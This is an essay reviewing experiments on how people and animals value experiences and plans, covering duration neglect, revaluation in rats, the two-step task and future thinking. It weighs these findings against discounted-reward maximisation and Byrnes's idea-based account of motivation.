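*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) provides the best-known evidence against the idea that worth adds up over time. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree. They expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

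The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, so anyone minimising total pain should have chosen the short one. Yet 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Their ratings during the trials suggest that they preferred it because the pain eased towards the end. After a minute, their discomfort was about 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 14, and it fell by 2.65 points on average as the water warmed. Of the 21 men whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, five did. When the researchers repeated the experiment without asking for ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

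Kahneman and colleagues explain the choices by the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. In an earlier study, people read series of discomfort ratings taken every five minutes and judged an episode rated 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant overall than one rated 2, 5, 8. The first has a larger total (19 against 15) but a lower average of peak and end (6 against 8). The rule leaves out how long the episode lasted, an omission known as duration neglect.

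Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, found the same neglect of duration with pleasant and unpleasant film clips, although one version of each clip was three times as long as the other. People may judge effort in a similar way. Shadmehr (2013), in *Surprisingly, when we recall a painful experience we seem not*, describes an experiment in which people preferred producing a force that tapered off gradually to one that ended quickly, even though the gradual one lasted longer.

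Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) recorded pain from moment to moment in 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. The patients later judged the total pain of the procedure. Their judgements correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain of the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from four minutes to more than an hour, but their length had no significant effect on how painful patients judged them to be.

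Long and short colonoscopies may differ in other ways, so a randomised trial gives better evidence. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman randomly assigned half of 682 patients to have a short, milder interval added to the end of the procedure. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did, although theirs had lasted longer.

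### How well the rule holds

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 results from studies of remembered experience. The average of peak and end correlated strongly with people's overall evaluations (r = 0.58), while duration had essentially no effect. The peak-end average predicted evaluations better than the first moment, the mildest moment or the overall trend did, and about as well as the average of all the moments.

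That last comparison matters for interpreting the rule because people may pick out two moments or roughly average the whole experience, and both methods ignore duration. Tully and Meyvis (2016) dispute that people give endings any inherent extra weight.

Many of these studies also asked a question that invites an average. Someone who says that July was hot isn't adding up its days, and someone who calls a film unpleasant may be describing its intensity. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2024) tested the rule on everyday well-being in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* and found that its effects depended on how they framed the request to look back. The cold-water experiment largely avoids this problem, because the men had to choose which trial to repeat.

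### A total that leaks

In a Cambridge study, *Retrospective Valuation of Experienced Outcome Encoded in Distinct Reward Representations*, Vestergaard and Schultz (2020) asked people to choose between experiences that had an actual total. They showed 27 men pairs of streams of gold coins of different sizes, at about three coins a second. In each pair, one stream grew and the other shrank. One often had up to four fewer coins, all taken from the same set. The men then chose which pot of money they wanted, and their payment depended on some of these choices.

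The model that described their choices is a running total that loses a fixed fraction, a, before each new coin:

new total = (1 − a) × old total + new coin

With a = 0.2, short streams compare as follows.

| Coins, in order | Plain total | Leaky total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 5.24 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 4.52 |
| 2, 3 | 5 | 4.60 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 4.88 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 3.60 |

The leaky total favours growth so strongly that it ranks the stream 2, 3 above 3, 2, 1, although its coins add up to less. It also favours the longer of two streams when the coins don't change in size. The men showed the same preferences in practice sessions, choosing the growing stream 63 per cent of the time when the streams were equally long, and the longer stream 81 per cent of the time when both were flat. People evidently don't always show duration neglect when they judge sequences.

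The men differed widely in how fast the total leaked. For 17 of them, the time constant of the leak (the time the total takes to lose about 63 per cent of its value) was between 2.3 and 25 seconds, and they chose wrongly 27 per cent of the time. The other ten had slower leaks or none, and chose wrongly 11 per cent of the time. A plain sum best described the seven with no leak. In brain scans, activity in the amygdala at the end of a stream followed the stream's plain total, while activity in the anterior insula followed the amount that had leaked away. The signal for the total was stronger in the men who chose well, and the signal for the leaked amount was stronger in the others. The brain may therefore register a total accurately even when the person chooses against it.

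A leaky total can also produce the preference for the longer cold-water trial. Suppose discomfort stays at 8.4 for a minute, then falls steadily to 5.7 over the next 30 seconds. If the total leaks with a time constant of 10 seconds, it ends at about 84 in the short trial and 66 in the long one, so the long trial seems better. With a time constant of 60 seconds, the totals are about 319 and 357, so the short trial seems better. It is a guess that pain leaks as coins do, but preferring the longer trial doesn't rule out every kind of adding.

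Calling this process a sum is partly a matter of description, however. If you multiply the leaky total by a, the formula becomes

new guess = old guess + a × (new coin − old guess)

The second description is a single estimate that starts at 0 and moves part of the way towards each new coin. Longer flat streams score higher because the estimate has had more time to rise. Both descriptions rank all streams in the same order, so only the men without a leak were clearly adding.

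### Whether duration neglect favours the switch rule

Byrnes thinks the neglect of duration, as in his example of a stubbed toe, suggests that the brain is close to the switch rule. The cold-water experiment doesn't directly support this. Under the switch rule, the value of a trial just before it begins is the discomfort of its first moment, which was the same in both trials. The men should therefore have had no preference, but more than two-thirds chose the long one. Under the rule, the beginning of an episode determines its value, but Alaybek and colleagues found that beginnings predict evaluations less well than peaks and ends.

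Byrnes's theory can also explain the preference through the stable concepts he uses to explain how people learn about holidays. Suppose a man has the concept "the trial with my left hand" in mind throughout, and each moment of discomfort moves its learned value a little towards the latest override. After a minute the value will be near −8.4, and it will rise towards −5.7 as the water warms. He will remember the long trial as the better one, and its extra length will hardly matter.

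But a summation learner would behave similarly if it attached its value to the same unchanging concept. With γ = 0.9 per second, steady discomfort of 8.4 would push the value towards −8.4/(1 − 0.9) = −84 while the trial lasted, and it would rise towards −57 in the milder water. So duration neglect could result from how the brain divides up experience, whichever rule it uses to learn.

The switch rule also needs a definition of a single reward. Sixty seconds of cold could be one reward, sixty rewards or two hundred. If the whole immersion counts as one reward, the size of that reward might grow with the immersion's length, and the rule would then make no prediction about duration.

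Alternatively, the brain may add up discomfort from moment to moment but fail to remember the total. Kahneman and colleagues believe that a man offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would take it rather than keep his hand in the slowly warming water. If so, people do take the extra half-minute into account when it is still ahead of them, and neglect it only when they look back.

Most of the men could say correctly which trial had been longer, so simple forgetting doesn't explain their choices. But their answers barely correlated with what they chose (r = 0.16). After comparing the durations, one man muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that duration neglect is a matter of attention, because people have the information and don't use it. This fits the idea-based picture in general better than it fits the switch rule in particular, since on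 the idea-based picture a fact that a person knows makes no difference until something brings it to mind. A defender of maximising can say that the men were minimising expected pain, since most of them judged the long trial less uncomfortable overall. However, most of them also knew that it had lasted longer, which would have corrected their estimate if they had used it.

The third explanation is a reward that depends on expectation. If only changes in discomfort register, the plunge into the water counts as −8.4, the steady cold as 0, and the warming as about +2.7. The short trial then totals −8.4 and the long one −5.7, so someone who adds up every reward prefers the long trial. (This leaves out the relief of taking the hand out, which would bring both totals back to 0.)

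### An experiment that would separate them

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the number of rewards while keeping the first, the last and the largest the same. *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* describes a task they could adapt. A monkey receives five squirts of juice, half a second apart, and then chooses between repeating that sequence and getting a different one, represented by a coloured square. This tests how the monkey judges a sequence in retrospect without requiring it to use words.

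Suppose the monkey instead gets either three or nine identical drops. The first drop comes equally soon in both cases, and every trial lasts equally long. In one version, the monkey chooses after experiencing each sequence once. In a second, it chooses between two coloured squares after learning over hundreds of trials which sequence follows each. TD learning can make a square's value reflect the sum of the rewards that follow it, without any memory of how long the sequence lasted. A third version uses the same training but delivers the drops at irregular moments, so each remains partly unexpected.

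| Explanation | One experience of each | Trained, regular drops | Trained, irregular drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values add up, but memory loses duration | Little preference | Prefers nine | Prefers nine |
| Values add up, but expected drops count for little | Little preference | Little preference | Prefers nine |
| Switch rule, with each drop a separate reward | No preference | No preference | No preference |

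Existing results hint at what the second version would show. The rats offered bundled rewards had learned what each choice would bring, and the rewards after the first affected their choices. The monkey whose dopamine neuron responded less as fewer rewards remained in a round had also been trained. I therefore expect trained monkeys to prefer nine drops, which would count against the strict switch rule. People would need a similar test with mild pain, using colours whose meaning they had learned only by experience, because someone who reads "nine shocks" can count them without having learned from the shocks themselves.

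## Revaluation experiments: whether pursuit follows a changed need

Experimenters can also keep the rewards the same and change how much an animal wants them. Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. A rat that relies on a stored value for pressing would keep pressing for a while, but one that judges the expected food afresh should press less straight away. Psychologists call such a change revaluation, or devaluation if the food becomes less attractive. They usually disconnect the lever for the test, so that the rat can't learn the food's new worth from food it earns by pressing.

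### Food that made rats ill

Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) reported the classic test. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. The researchers then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got food for it, those that had developed an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

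Both groups had learned to press the lever and both had fallen ill, so the difference between them must come from knowing which food the lever produced. If a rat had stored only a value for pressing, say 5, that value would still have been 5 at the test, because the rat hadn't pressed the lever since the illness.

But Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that after long training, rats kept pressing even when they no longer wanted the food. The usual explanation is that pressing has become a habit. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes explains this in terms of thoughts. Someone who has often walked to a shelf for sweets may come to find the thought of walking there appealing in itself, and set off without thinking of sweets.

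Dayan and Berridge (2014) suggest in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that long training may instead make the animal's expectation less specific, so that it expects something like "tasty food" rather than a particular flavour. An aversion to that flavour would then have little effect on its pressing, even though it was still acting on an expected outcome. So a rat that keeps pressing isn't necessarily acting on a stored value.

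### Having to taste it first

When an animal's need changes, it often seems not to know how this affects the value of its food. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson showed this with rats that had learned, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had earlier received sugar water and pellets while thirsty, with no lever or chain present, strongly preferred the lever. Balleine and Dickinson used the term incentive learning for how an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state.

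The same thing happens with hunger. Rats trained to press for pellets while hungry pressed less when full only if they had already eaten the pellets while full. Long training made this experience less effective, apparently because the rats had eaten so many pellets while hungry, not because they had pressed so often. More meals of pellets while full restored the effect.

Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth. The aversion he had acquired did not influence his plan until he was close to carrying it out.

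Balleine had noticed something similar in his rats. After pressing the lever, a rat had to walk to a food tray and push open a flap. Rats that were trained hungry and tested full, and had never eaten the pellets when full, pressed the lever often but didn't open the flap. Rats that were trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Opening the flap, the last step before the food, depended on the rats' current hunger, even though pressing the lever still depended on their past experience.

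### A disgusting taste that rats suddenly wanted

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that rats could also respond correctly to a need they had apparently never felt before. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and about eight seconds later a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

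The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of severe salt deficiency, and the next day presented the levers without squirts. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing had never done anything. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more excited. When the squirts resumed later that day, the rats now liked the salt's taste, but tasting it didn't make the lever more attractive. Several days later, when their salt levels were normal again, they had partly lost interest in the lever.

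A TD learner couldn't do this. Every experience with the salt lever had been bad, so the lever's stored value would have stayed negative until the rat tasted the salt in its new state.

Earlier experiments had produced milder versions of this result. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes rats that drank a bitter or sour liquid because it had once come mixed with salt, although they had never tasted salt while deficient in it. Robinson and Berridge's experiment is more striking because its rats came to want something they had found disgusting.

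### Why the thirsty rats failed

The thirsty rats had to learn from experience that sugar water was worth more to them, while the salt-deficient rats seemed to know the worth of salt already. Dayan and Berridge point to a difference in the kind of learning involved. The salt lever was a Pavlovian cue, a signal for an outcome that came whatever the rat did, while pressing for sugar water was an instrumental action, which the rat performed for its result. Dayan and Berridge propose that a Pavlovian cue can call up the sensation it predicts, here saltiness, and that the brain then judges that sensation by the body's present state. To evaluate an instrumental action, a rat may instead have to rely on its memory of how good the outcome was.

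Dayan and Berridge also discuss an alternative from earlier work by Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan. A thirsty rat may work out that sugar water is now more valuable, but be unsure because the situation is new. If the brain follows whichever system's prediction is more certain, the rat will follow its old habit until it tastes the sugar water while thirsty. Predictions from a Pavlovian cue may be more certain because the rat doesn't have to judge whether its own action will work. Dayan and Berridge call the case "still open".

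Byrnes thinks the distance between the thought and the outcome matters more than the kind of learning. In his model, the salt lever makes one set of predictors signal that salt is coming, and innate circuits that detect the salt deficiency then overrule the learned guess that the lever is bad. This works only if the prediction of salt is strong when the rat sees the lever. Byrnes proposes that predictions of tastes and other bodily events fade over a few seconds or a few distracting steps, while predictions of valence reach much further back. The squirt of salt followed the lever directly, but the thirsty rats had to press, walk to the drink and open a flap. The thought of pressing therefore brought little expectation of drinking, and its appeal depended on what the rats had learned while hungry.

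The flap result supports Byrnes, since opening the flap is also an action with a result, yet it changed with the rats' needs without any tasting. A defender of the other view could reply that the flap is a Pavlovian cue, or that it smelled of food. But distance from the food also seems to matter among Pavlovian cues. Dayan and Berridge cite experiments in which a cue paired directly with food lost its effect as soon as the food lost its value, while a cue paired only with another cue was less affected.

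Byrnes also discusses a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague that at first seems to count against his view. In his simplified description, rats could get salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For half of them, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, it was the other way round. When the researchers later made all the rats salt-deficient, those that had met more salt water in the cage pressed the lever more, though it was now disconnected. Whether the lever had produced salt water or plain water made no difference. Byrnes infers that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that this made whatever they thought of doing more appealing. On his reading, they pressed the lever because it was an obvious thing to do, not to get salt.

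His account still has weak points. Byrnes conceded in January 2026 that he had oversimplified the watermelon story, which suggests that nausea doesn't extend far into a plan. After Dickinson had gagged on the fruit, even the thought of eating watermelon in the distant future would presumably have made him feel sick, so some bodily predictions do reach further. Byrnes also admits that the rats may have been slightly short of salt earlier in their lives and eaten slightly salty food, in which case they could have generalised from that experience.

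A more serious difficulty is that rats can change their response without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain where Byrnes thinks thoughts arise. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment in which rats without one still changed their response to something associated with salt when they first became salt-deficient. This supports Byrnes's claim that deeper, innate circuits judge the taste. But it shows that at least some of these sudden changes don't require a thought in his sense, so the salt experiment is weaker evidence for idea-based motivation than it first appears.

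Repeating the salt experiment with ten seconds of distractions between the lever and the squirt would be one way to compare the explanations. The lever would still be a Pavlovian cue. If Byrnes is right, most of the sudden attraction should disappear, even in rats that had clearly learned to avoid the lever.

### Stored values that change at once

An immediate change in behaviour doesn't prove that an animal has looked ahead. *Reward Bases* (2024) presents a model in which the brain stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights the values by current need. For food and water,

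V = m(food) × V(food) + m(water) × V(water)

where each m is the weight for that need. Suppose one lever has a stored food value of 4 and another has a stored water value of 4, and both weights are 1. If a large meal reduces the weight on food to 0.2, the food lever's value falls from 4 to 0.8, while the water lever's stays at 4. The rat's preference changes before it presses either lever, although it hasn't imagined any consequences. For salt, the weight could go from −1 to +1 when the body runs short, and a lever with a stored salt value of 4 would go from −4 to 4.

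Such a model can pass the salt test only if something, perhaps an innate circuit, sets the weight correctly for a need the animal has never felt. It also doesn't easily explain the thirsty rats' behaviour, unless their weights depend on experience or their stored values don't distinguish sugar water from food.

Dopamine recordings also show that the brain does more than store one value for each cue. *Reward Bases* cites an experiment in which the dopamine response to a lever was lower on the first trial after its reward had lost value. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024), rats that had eaten until they were full soon released less dopamine in response to food cues, although they had not experienced the cues with the devalued food. In the salt experiment, when salt-deficient rats saw the salt lever, a marker of recent neural activity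 rose by more than 450 per cent in a midbrain area rich in dopamine neurons. Salt deficiency without the lever had no significant effect there.

These findings mean the circuit claim needs revising. Dopamine neurons may still signal an error in discounted value, but that value must reflect the animal's present needs as well as its past rewards.

### Rats at a fork and jays at breakfast

To evaluate an outcome afresh, an animal has to represent it before acting. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported a possible case of this in recordings from the rat hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation. Many neurons there fire when the rat is in a particular place, so researchers can estimate from their activity which place the brain is representing. When rats paused at a choice point in a maze, the represented position moved ahead of the animal, first down one path and then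 down the other.

This is close to what Byrnes describes when a person thinks of going to the gym and then of going to a café. But a planner that maximises reward might also examine the paths one at a time. The sweeps may not even be part of a choice, because a network that has learned a route might run through it automatically when the rat stops at a familiar place. To show that the rat was using the sweeps to choose, researchers would have to show that the sweeps affected its judgement of each path, for example by interrupting them.

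Western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it, seem to prepare for a need that hasn't yet arisen. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues reported an experiment in which jays spent some mornings in a room where they got breakfast and others in a room where they got none. One evening the researchers gave the birds nuts and places to store them in both rooms. The jays didn't know which room they would wake up in, and they stored more nuts in the one without breakfast.

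The simplest explanation is that jays tend to hide food in places where they have been hungry. A second experiment addressed this by offering breakfast in both rooms, with a different food in each. The jays tended to store each food in the room where it wasn't served. But they might inherit a tendency to spread different foods around, which would produce the same result without any planning for the next day.

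Even if the jays were planning, the experiments don't show whether they were maximising discounted future reward or acting because the idea of food in an empty room seemed good.

### People in the two-step task

The best-known test of whether people choose by stored values or by planning is the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. On each round, the player chooses between two symbols. A circle, for example, might lead to a blue screen 70 per cent of the time and to a green screen otherwise, while a square does the reverse. Each screen offers a choice between two pictures, and each picture's chance of paying money drifts slowly over the session.

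The informative rounds are those in which a shape leads to its less likely screen. Suppose a woman picks the circle, lands on the green screen and wins. If she acts on a stored value for the circle, the win makes her more likely to pick the circle again. If she plans, she should switch to the square, which leads to the green screen more often. For example, if she now rates the green screen at 0.5 and the blue one at 0.4, the circle is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43 and the square is worth 0.47.

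Daw and colleagues found signs of both patterns and concluded that people combine stored values with planning. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged this in 2020. They showed that simulated players who only plan, but misunderstand the task, can appear to use both methods. When they gave people clearer instructions, with a story that explained why the unusual results happened, the players behaved almost entirely like planners. Much of what researchers had taken for reliance on stored values may therefore have been confusion about the task.

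Even when people have stored values, planning may help shape them. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022) adapted the task and asked people how much they liked an irrelevant feature they had seen while choosing. Rewards changed these ratings, but the change depended on whether the person should have made that choice, given how the task worked. How much a person likes something may therefore depend on their reasoning about rewards as well as on the rewards that followed it.

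Researchers have also struggled to produce in people the habits that long training gives rats. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018. They trained people briefly or extensively, made an outcome worthless, and tested whether the extensively trained group was more likely to keep responding for it. It wasn't, even in two attempts to repeat the one published study that had found the effect. There is therefore little experimental support for assuming that well-practised human action is controlled by stored values. People may still have habits that these experiments failed to produce, because a few days of practice in a laboratory is very little compared with years of driving the same way home, and people in an experiment pay attention to what they are doing.

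### A planner would pass the same tests

Most of these results favour evaluating expected outcomes over relying on one stored value for each cue or action. They don't favour idea-based motivation over maximising, because an agent can maximise discounted reward by planning. Dayan and Berridge define value in just this way, as a discounted sum that depends on the state of the body, m:

V(s, m) = r(s, m) + γr(s′, m) + γ²r(s″, m) + …

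Here s is the present situation, s′ and s″ are the ones that follow, and r(s, m) is what the outcome in a situation is worth to an animal in state m. When m changes, a planner puts the new rewards into the same formula. Suppose a salty squirt one step away is worth −4 to a rat with enough salt and 3 to a deficient one. With γ = 0.9, the lever's value changes from −3.6 to 2.7. Under the switch rule without discounting, it changes from −4 to 3. If the rat acts on the thought of salt, that thought changes from unpleasant to appealing. On all three accounts, the rat should avoid the lever when it has enough salt and approach it as soon as it is deficient.

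The salt experiment does rule out some planners. Byrnes explained why in an early post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which he has since replaced because of its mistakes. A planner would fail if it had learned the value of salt only from past rewards, since all of those were bad. It would succeed if it could use its own reward system to work out what salt would be worth now. Byrnes doubts that a brain could do this, because the real reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and several brain areas, which the brain can't easily simulate for an imagined situation. But an innate circuit that turns "salt is coming" into a good or bad signal would be enough for a planner to judge one taste.

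The thirsty rats' failure isn't good evidence against maximising either, because a planner that doesn't know what sugar water is worth when it is thirsty has no reason to prefer it. The two-step task doesn't help answer the question, since each round gives at most one reward and so leaves the player no series of rewards to add up.

Revaluation could separate the accounts if a cue led to two rewards and the experimenter changed the value of only the later one. Suppose a light signals a food pellet at once and a squirt of salt ten seconds later, and the rat then becomes salt-deficient, which raises the squirt's value from −4 to 3. If the rat adds up discounted rewards, with a discount factor γ of 0.9 per second, the light's value should rise by 0.9¹⁰ × 7, or about 2.4. Under a strict switch rule, the light's value shouldn't rise at all, because the pellet comes first. On the idea-based account,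 the light's value should rise if the light brings the salt to mind, and a reminder of the salt should raise it further, even in a rat that already knows what is coming.

The reminder is the difficult part with rats, because a sound that brings salt to mind may also make the rat expect extra salt. With people, the experimenter can explain beforehand that the reminder doesn't affect what they will receive.

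## Human studies of imagining, planning and intending

Researchers can ask people what they are thinking about, and can ask them to think about something else, which changes their thoughts without changing the rewards. The idea-based and maximising accounts should predict different choices in that case. Human studies can also show how people search through possible plans and how often they act on a plan that seems good.

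### A holiday next to a sum of money

In 2010 Jan Peters and Christian Büchel asked people about events they had planned for the coming months, then had them choose between money now and a larger sum later. For some choices, the screen also named an event the person had planned for around the date of the later payment. These reminders made people more willing to wait, especially those who reported more mental imagery while choosing. Psychologists use the term "episodic future thinking" for imagining a specific event in one's own future.

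It isn't obvious why someone who maximises future reward would respond to the reminder. Suppose a woman is choosing between €20 now and €35 in six weeks, when she will be on holiday. Today she values the €20 at 20, the €35 at 18 and the holiday at 30. She will go on holiday whichever payment she takes, so taking the €20 gives a total of 20 + 30 = 50 and waiting gives 18 + 30 = 48. To maximise reward, she should take the €20. On Byrnes's account, the reminder can add the holiday to her thought of waiting but not to her thought of taking the €20. If the holiday counts for only a tenth of its value in that thought, waiting scores 18 + 3 = 21 against 20 for taking the money now, so she waits.

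A defender of maximising can answer that the reminder gave the participant useful information. She may not have considered that she would need spending money on holiday, or the reminder may have made six weeks seem shorter. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find.

Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit (2022) combined 174 results and found that imagining future events made choices more far-sighted by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The effect was larger when the events were pleasant, vivid and related to the delayed reward. Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters (2017), in *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents*, also found this effect in 44 people aged 13 to 16.

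Thinking about the past reduces discounting less than thinking about the future does. In *Mix and Match*, O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018) found that 160 adults discounted less after cues to future events than after cues to recent ones. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) found that recalling past episodes reduced discounting only under some conditions and on some measures. A pleasant thought is therefore not enough by itself to reduce discounting. For Byrnes's weighted sum to explain these results, the pleasant event has to become part of the plan the person is considering.

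### Whether people preview the reward

Imagining the future is usually thought to make people more patient by giving them a preview of the reward, so that they feel its full value now. Kinley (2023) questions this explanation in the doctoral thesis *Time in mind*. If it is right, the more people feel as though they are living through the event, the more patient they should become.

Kinley and colleagues asked students to describe an event about 90 days away. One group chose something in their own lives, such as moving into a new flat, and the other chose a public event, such as an election. The students then chose between earlier and later payments, and the title of their event appeared whenever the later payment was 90 days away. Students who imagined a personal event rated their sense of "pre-experiencing" it at 72 out of 100 on average, compared with 55 for those who imagined a public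 event. Across two experiments, personal events made students more patient than public events did. But the sense of pre-experiencing didn't explain the difference. In the first experiment, its correlation with the effect on choices was close to zero (r = −0.07).

That experiment is weak evidence by itself, because the groups' choices differed only after the researchers removed 16 outliers from a sample of 146. The students also rated their imagery when they wrote about the event, and it may have been more or less vivid when they made their choices. Another problem, which Kinley points out, is that many of the events had nothing to do with the money, and someone who vividly imagines a camping trip isn't imagining what $100 would buy.

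Other evidence, including the result from Rösch and colleagues, suggests that vividness does matter. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015), in *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, report that healthy people who described future events in more sensory detail became more patient when cued. These participants had imagined spending the money itself, so previewing a reward may help people wait for it. That doesn't easily explain why imagining a camping trip would make people wait for unrelated money.

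Kinley suggests that personal events may work because they remind people of who they are and what they want from life. This is close to Byrnes's view that a plan's appeal depends on the concepts a person associates with it. But the experiments didn't vary personal importance separately from the other differences between events such as a new flat and an election.

### People who can barely imagine their future

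The case of K.C., a Canadian man, suggests that people don't need to imagine a future reward in order to value it. After a motorcycle accident, he lost his memory of every event in his life. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. said he didn't know, and described his mind as blank. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, found that he still discounted future money about as steeply as healthy people do.

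Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, tested K.C. and five other people with amnesia. Their ability to describe imagined future events ranged from low average to severely impaired. They chose between an immediate payment and $100 or $2,000 after a delay of one week to ten years, and all six discounted the delayed payments within the range of 20 healthy people. Afterwards, four, including K.C., said they had relied on a "gut feeling", and another said he had estimated inflation and interest rates. None spontaneously reported imagining how they would spend the money, and K.C. said only that he supposed he would put it in the bank.

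Kwan then repeated the choices with reminders of personal events, such as a granddaughter's birthday. Most of the six still became more patient. One man, D.G., scored in the lowest one per cent for imagining future events, but the reminders affected his choices more than they affected most healthy people's. The reminders had the least effect on K.C. and another man, D.A., who had the most widespread damage. It is hard to draw firm conclusions from six people, particularly since some healthy participants became less patient when reminded.

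Palombo and colleagues found that reminders had no effect on their own amnesic patients. They asked patients to imagine specific invented scenes, such as spending $54 at a bar in a month's time, whereas Kwan's team used events from the patients' real lives. A patient can know that his granddaughter has a birthday next month, and care about it, without being able to picture the party. This could explain why the results differed, but neither team tested it directly.

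Some other groups who imagine the future poorly do discount more steeply. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports this in people with Alzheimer's disease and in people with milder memory problems. Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021), in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, describe the same combination in people with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Neither finding shows that poor imagination causes the steeper discounting, because dementia affects many abilities and this frontal area also responds to how much people value many kinds of reward.

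The amnesia results are good evidence that people can value a later payment without imagining a detailed scene. They are compatible with Byrnes's account, because a thought in his sense can be a bare fact, such as "$2,000 in a year", but they don't support it over discounting. K.C.'s gut feeling could have been the valence of a thought, the output of a discounted-value calculation, or the result of a quick comparison of amounts and dates like the one Ericson and colleagues proposed.

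### Plans that begin with a loss

The choices so far required little planning. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied longer sequences of choices, in which people had to decide how far ahead to look. Their 46 participants had to plan two to eight moves between six boxes on a screen. Each box offered two possible moves, and every move won or lost a known amount. Eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 sequences, too many to check one by one.

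Participants won or lost 20 on most moves, won 140 on some, and took a large loss on others. The large loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third. The first group could always avoid the large loss without earning less. For the other two groups, the best route sometimes went through the large loss to reach a win of 140. Participants often missed these routes, particularly when the loss came late in a long sequence.

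Huys and colleagues explained this with a model in which people add up the wins and losses along a route but may stop at any step and count everything after it as 0. Suppose a person has a 50 per cent chance of stopping after a large loss and a 20 per cent chance of stopping after any other outcome. One route loses 70 and then wins 140, and another wins 20 twice. The first route totals 70 and the second 40, but in the model they are worth −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0 and 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. The person therefore tends to choose the second route, even though its total is lower.

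A constant 20 per cent chance of stopping at each step, like a constant chance of dying, would give later outcomes the same weights as exponential discounting with γ = 0.8. Huys and colleagues found that an outcome's weight also depends on the outcomes before it. For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other outcomes. Participants also disliked losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked equal gains, but this didn't account for the higher chance of stopping.

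Huys and colleagues conclude that a large loss stops the search by reflex, much as the brain drops a thought with negative valence in Byrnes's account. Anyone who can't check all 256 sequences has to skip some, and skipping those that start badly is often a sensible way to limit a search for the best sum. But a sensible searcher should skip fewer of them when skipping means giving up more reward, and the study found no reliable difference between its three groups. Participants with more symptoms of low mood, all in the healthy range, were more likely to stop after large losses but no more likely to stop elsewhere.

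The idea that people discard bad thoughts can't explain the whole pattern either. The best model, which predicted 91 per cent of choices, still added up several outcomes along each route it kept. When only three moves remained, participants often accepted a loss of 70 to reach the win of 140. On Byrnes's account, they could do this if they thought of both together, as the man on the stairs thinks of the sweater.

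Participants also made a mistake that is hard to explain as a shortened search. From one box, moving to a second box lost 20 but gave them the chance to win 140 on the next move. With at least two moves left, they did this about 90 per cent of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer reach the 140 and would have done better to take a gain of 20, but they still moved to the second box about 40 per cent of the time. The second box seemed to have become attractive in itself, as a concept can in Byrnes's theory, but a stored value from ordinary TD learning would have the same effect.

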